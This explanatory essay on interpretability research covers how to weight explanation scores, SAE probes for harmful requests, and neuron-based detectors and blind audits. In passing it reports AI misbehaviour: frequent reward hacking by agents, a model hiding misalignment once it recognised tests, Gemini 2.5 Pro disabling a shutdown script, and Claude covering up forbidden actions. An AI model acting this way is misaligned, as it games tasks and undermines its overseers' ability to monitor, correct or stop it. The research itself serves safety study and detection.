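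Researchers also have less power to inflate the count of explained parts when those parts are subcomponents rather than transcoder features. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, but the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in each of four runs when researchers made room for eight times as many. It is unknown whether this holds for large models, since the decomposed model had only four layers.

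### Average loss favors common text

Weighting by the average loss gives most of the weight to units that help a little on a lot of text. Suppose a feature for punctuation is active on 5% of tokens and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats each time, where a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. Another feature is active on one token in a million and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time, raising the probability of the right token almost 150-fold. Their average contributions per token are

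$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 10^{-3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{-6}\times 5 = 5\times10^{-6}.$$

The punctuation feature gets 200 times as much weight as the rare one. A perfect explanation of the rare feature would hardly change the importance-weighted score, even if the model would fail without that feature on the text where it is active.

Rare features could still matter as a group. If a network had 100 features like the one for punctuation and 100,000 like the rare one, the common features would contribute 0.1 nats per token in total and the rare ones 0.5. The rare features would hold five sixths of the weight, and a sample of 100 units drawn in proportion to importance would contain about 83 of them. The weighted score would show whether researchers can explain rare features in general, but failing to explain any particular one would barely change it.

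Averaging the squared effect instead gives $0.05\times0.02^2 = 2\times10^{-5}$ for punctuation and $10^{-6}\times5^2 = 2.5\times10^{-5}$ for the rare feature, so the rare feature now counts slightly more. Both averages are reasonable measures of a feature's effect on the output, and no measurement of the model can determine which one to use.

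## Should explanations be weighted by their relevance to safety?

Neither the plain average nor the loss-weighted one takes account of why people want the explanations. Many researchers look inside models because they hope to catch one that deceives its users, helps with an attack or hides what it is doing. The case for weighting explanations by safety relevance goes like this:

1. People want explanations partly so that they can detect and prevent harmful behavior.
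2. The units behind such behavior may be active so rarely that ablating them hardly changes the average loss.
3. A plain average gives these units little total weight if there are few of them, and a loss-weighted average may give them almost none.

If so, a research team could do well on both averages without being able to explain the units that matter most for safety. Take an invented network of 10,000 units:

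| Units | Number | Explanation score | Share of total effect on loss | Share of total effect on harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to explain | 9,000 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| Harder to explain | 990 | 0.5 | 9.99% | 0% |
| Involved in deception | 10 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 100% |

The plain mean and the loss-weighted mean are both 0.86, but the mean weighted by effect on harmful behavior is 0.20. Explaining the last ten units perfectly would raise each of the first two means by less than 0.001.

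A safety weight could be defined as

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\,h(x)\,|e_i(x)|\,\big],$$

where $Q$ is a collection of inputs, $e_i(x)$ is the change in the probability of a harmful response to $x$ when a researcher ablates unit $i$, and $h(x)$ is how bad that response would be. This is still a kind of causal importance, with a different set of inputs and a different outcome. But researchers have to decide what counts as harmful and how much each harm matters.

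### Are the units behind harmful behavior rare?

Some safety-related behavior depends heavily on very few units. In a November 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features for detecting harm were interacting with features for refusal, which made the model's attention heads attend less to the correct option. Steering a single refusal feature in the negative direction raised accuracy to 93%.

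Negatively steering the feature reversed 87% of the drop. Negative steering can do more than cancel a feature's normal effect, so this result doesn't show that the feature caused 87% of the drop.

In other cases, the units that matter for safety are numerous and also serve other purposes. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of the neurons in several language models as safety neurons. Replacing the activations of only these neurons restored over 90% of the models' safety performance without affecting their general ability. But the safety neurons overlapped significantly with the neurons that matter most for helpfulness, and safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns in the same neurons. Researchers couldn't learn which pattern is the safe one from a high safety weight on such a neuron, so they would need a more detailed description of it.

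Harmful behavior can also be common. *Reward hacking* means getting credit for a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models, working as agents on three common benchmarks, did this in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. A unit involved in reward hacking could be active in most of these attempts and still have little effect on average loss, which researchers typically measure on web text. So the second premise often depends less on how rare the behavior is than on which inputs researchers choose. Measuring importance on records of agents at work would fix part of the problem without requiring anyone to label particular units as dangerous.

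### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a practical safety task, detecting users who ask for something harmful, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so they chose a task that people could state without mentioning interpretability.

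A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) got the model to comply. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The final test used other sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Both sets also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to rewrite a dangerous-sounding request in capital letters. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test.

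The researchers compared two kinds of classifier, both using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A *linear probe* uses the whole list of activations $x$, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a small set $S$ of SAE features:

$$\sigma(w\cdot x+b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j\in S} w_j f_j(x)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability, and $b$ and the weights $w$ are learned during training. Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to do better on new kinds of prompt because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

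The linear probe was almost perfect, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe but generalized worse, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team also trained a probe on the SAE's complete reconstruction of the activations. It did worse than a probe on the original activations by these amounts:

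| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAE therefore lost some information that mattered mainly for recognizing unfamiliar attacks. An SAE could recover most of a model's loss and still have this fault.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data for both methods. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes unless they had also read the data by hand. But Kantamneni and others, whom they cite, found similar flaws by looking at the text that most strongly activates a linear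 probe.

The results fit part of the complaint about easy units. Smith and colleagues remark that the few cases where SAEs clearly beat other methods tend to involve fairly simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). Harmful intent is less simple, and the SAE may have failed to learn it. It's also possible that the model doesn't represent it as a single concept, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

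Smith and colleagues also recommend reporting explanation scores weighted by $q_i$, the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i s_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

They give the extreme example of an SAE where most features each detect one pair of tokens and a small number of other features do everything else. Suppose 100,000 pair features are each active on one token in 100,000 and have an explanation score of 0.9, while 3,000 other features are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain mean score is 0.88, but the mean weighted by frequency is 0.10. In their own SAEs, more frequent features tended to have lower explanation scores at every level of sparsity. A plain average therefore overstates how well people can explain the features that are active on a typical token.

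Frequency weighting can make things worse for safety, though, because it gives hardly any weight to a rare feature, even if that feature controls whether the model deceives someone.

### What follows from a failed probe?

Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE gives a complete decomposition. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs.

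Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of harmful request, and a perfect SAE has a separate feature for each. A sparse probe that uses five features would catch 5% of the requests, while a linear probe could combine all 100 directions and catch nearly all of them. We therefore couldn't judge the quality of the SAE from the sparse probe's poor result.

One of the DeepMind authors replied that the team's change of mind didn't rest on this experiment alone. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived. He also argued that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

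Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the full reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE had captured and still did worse on new kinds of prompts, which is direct evidence that this SAE missed something that mattered for the task.

When an ordinary method beats an SAE, Marks also takes this as evidence that people need interpretability in general less than they thought. He counts a linear probe as an ordinary method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds.

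Marks suggests a fairer test, in which people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. SHIFT removed gender from the classifier of professions this way. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this shows the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he maintains that few other methods could solve the general problem of removing an unwanted influence when no labeled data separates it from the wanted one. For example, a model's answers might reflect what it represents as true or what it predicts its user believes, and the two could match on every question for which researchers have an answer.

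### Judging methods by the problems they solve

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had turned this experience into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a real safety goal, then a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that tracks progress toward that goal. They think their earlier SAE research went too slowly because they measured reconstruction and sparsity instead. They could lower the reconstruction error, but they didn't know what that would allow anyone to do.

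Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had unexpectedly found no misaligned behavior in its alignment tests, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than an ordinary steering vector. The direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have created the behavior it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers need to check for it.

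They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Under this approach, it may be acceptable to explain only the easy parts of a network. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behavior, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance. They think the field's practical successes come from the legible part, and they are willing to leave the rest unexplained. Critics describe interpretability in much the same way but see this as a problem. Whether it is one depends on whether dangerous behavior comes from the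 legible part. We can't tell from past successes, because they include only cases where the tools worked.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. For years its interpretability team had aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and there were also new reasons to want results soon:

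- **Misbehavior in use:** Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
- **Less visible reasoning:** Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
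- **Training:** Anthropic wants to catch misaligned behavior during training and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

DeepMind and Anthropic have similar policies for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's team found that reading a model's output often works surprisingly well, while Anthropic's team expects it to become less effective over time.

Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking show that this kind of work can be useful without a full decomposition. The company found a direction in the model's activations by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The web text that most strongly activates this direction includes a passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. Probes for reward hacking caught cases that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they generalized well beyond their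 training data. Describing the direction by its strongest activations has the usual weaknesses of that method, but the monitor's accuracy doesn't depend on a complete description.

None of this work weights explanation scores by relevance to safety. Researchers have mostly replaced the scores with tests of whether a method helps solve a safety problem.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

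*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows program, combines the two measures by using descriptions of neurons to choose neurons for safety tasks. If the descriptions were wrong about the neurons that matter, the chosen neurons would be of little use.

Each neuron adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed list of numbers $v_i$ to the model's running total:

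$$x \;\to\; x + a_i v_i.$$

A neuron's activation can serve as a detector and $v_i$ as a steering vector, without further training or labeled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and the concepts that $v_i$ adds to the output.

The results depended on what the neurons were compared with:

| Task | Result for neurons |
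|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples |
| Steering a model's behavior | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviors |

Doing worse than a trained classifier matters when labeled examples exist. A new kind of harm may have no labeled examples, in which case keyword or similarity search is the more relevant comparison. But someone still has to name the harm before choosing the neurons.

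These successes contrast with 2023 work by Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons chosen based on their explanations mostly had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Shone and Dunlap also used information about what each neuron adds to the output, which the older explanations left out. The models and tasks differ too, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions.

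Shone and Dunlap also examined *unlearning*, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested for cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped show how. A test that only checked whether the model still answered dangerous questions would have rated some of these methods as successful.

### Can a task score replace understanding?

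DeepMind's linear probe shows that a method can solve a safety task almost perfectly without explaining anything. That may be enough for someone who only wants to block harmful requests. But the probe's score doesn't measure how well people understand the model, and the probe may not work as well on a different kind of danger.

Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly tells itself to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They also argue that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher who claims to know why a model does something can predict the effect of a new intervention and then test that prediction.

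A commenter on the essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more harshly that interpretability takes more resources than methods that only look at a model's output, so if both face the same test, only research that passes it will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. The commenter expects the task score to crowd out the other measure, even if researchers intend to keep both.

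The comment applies this to *natural language autoencoders*, a tool for turning activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both models receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The tool doesn't have separate units, so it has no average over units to weight. But the commenter points out that researchers can't trace which part of the activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model may make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. They used other methods to check what the tool suggested about Claude Opus 4.6, including that the model sometimes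 believed it was being tested without saying so.

### Lists of known dangers and blind audits

Safety weights reflect only the dangers people thought to list. If the list covers violence, pornography and terrorism, units involved in deceiving a supervisor get no weight. Adding deception to the list would still leave out other dangers nobody thought of. A team that follows the weights will also spend its effort on dangers it already knows about, for which it could often collect labeled examples and train a probe instead.

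Opinions differ on how much this matters. Marks guesses that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks more of it comes from overseeing known kinds of reasoning for which researchers can't get suitable data. The DeepMind study seems to treat discovery as the more promising use of SAEs.

In *blind auditing*, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or behavior, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Nobody has to decide in advance which units are relevant. Explanations count only if they help find the behavior, so explaining many trivial units perfectly may earn no credit.

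But investigators may succeed in a blind audit without understanding the model. In a 2025 study that Nanda and colleagues describe, Marks and others gave investigators a dataset that included a small share of obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, and Marks agrees that searching by meaning was a strong baseline. A real developer's training data might contain no such documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this concern. In an automated auditing benchmark on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the training data.

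Shone and Dunlap audited fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They looked for backdoors (behaviors that a particular trigger sets off), broad misbehavior caused by narrow training, and traits that one model passes to another through seemingly unrelated data. The comparison is powerful, but it requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared. If a behavior develops gradually during ordinary training, there may be no clean version.

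A blind audit also covers only dangers that its designers can think of and train into a model. But the investigators don't know which behavior was trained in, so the audit tests whether a method can find an unknown problem of that kind, which is more than a fixed list tests.

The number of audits also matters. If investigators find 8 of 10 hidden behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. They also need to examine some models with no hidden behaviors. Otherwise, a method that raises many suspicions about every model would look good because some of those suspicions would be correct.

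### Could broad understanding pay off later?

Safety researchers may need to understand how models work in general before they can recognize the problems that matter. In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, one critic argued that important scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. If so, weighting research by its current relevance to safety would discourage the work with the largest eventual benefits.

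Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, and say members of their own team disagree about how much undirected research there should be. But they think the field already has too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. Marks doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate explanations are worth much more than vague ones. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already.

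The dispute also depends on how much work it takes to explain a network broadly. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to test explanations of neurons at scale. Tigges and colleagues found that they could use descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons more strongly than any text in a ten-billion-token collection. This matters for safety because a dangerous behavior may depend on inputs that no existing text contains. If describing every neuron becomes easy, there is less need to choose which ones to explain.

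Shone and Dunlap's detectors somewhat support the case for breadth. The pair searched general descriptions of neurons to find suitable ones, then used them for particular safety tasks. If researchers had described only the neurons already linked to known dangers, an auditor looking for an unfamiliar behavior would have had much less to search.
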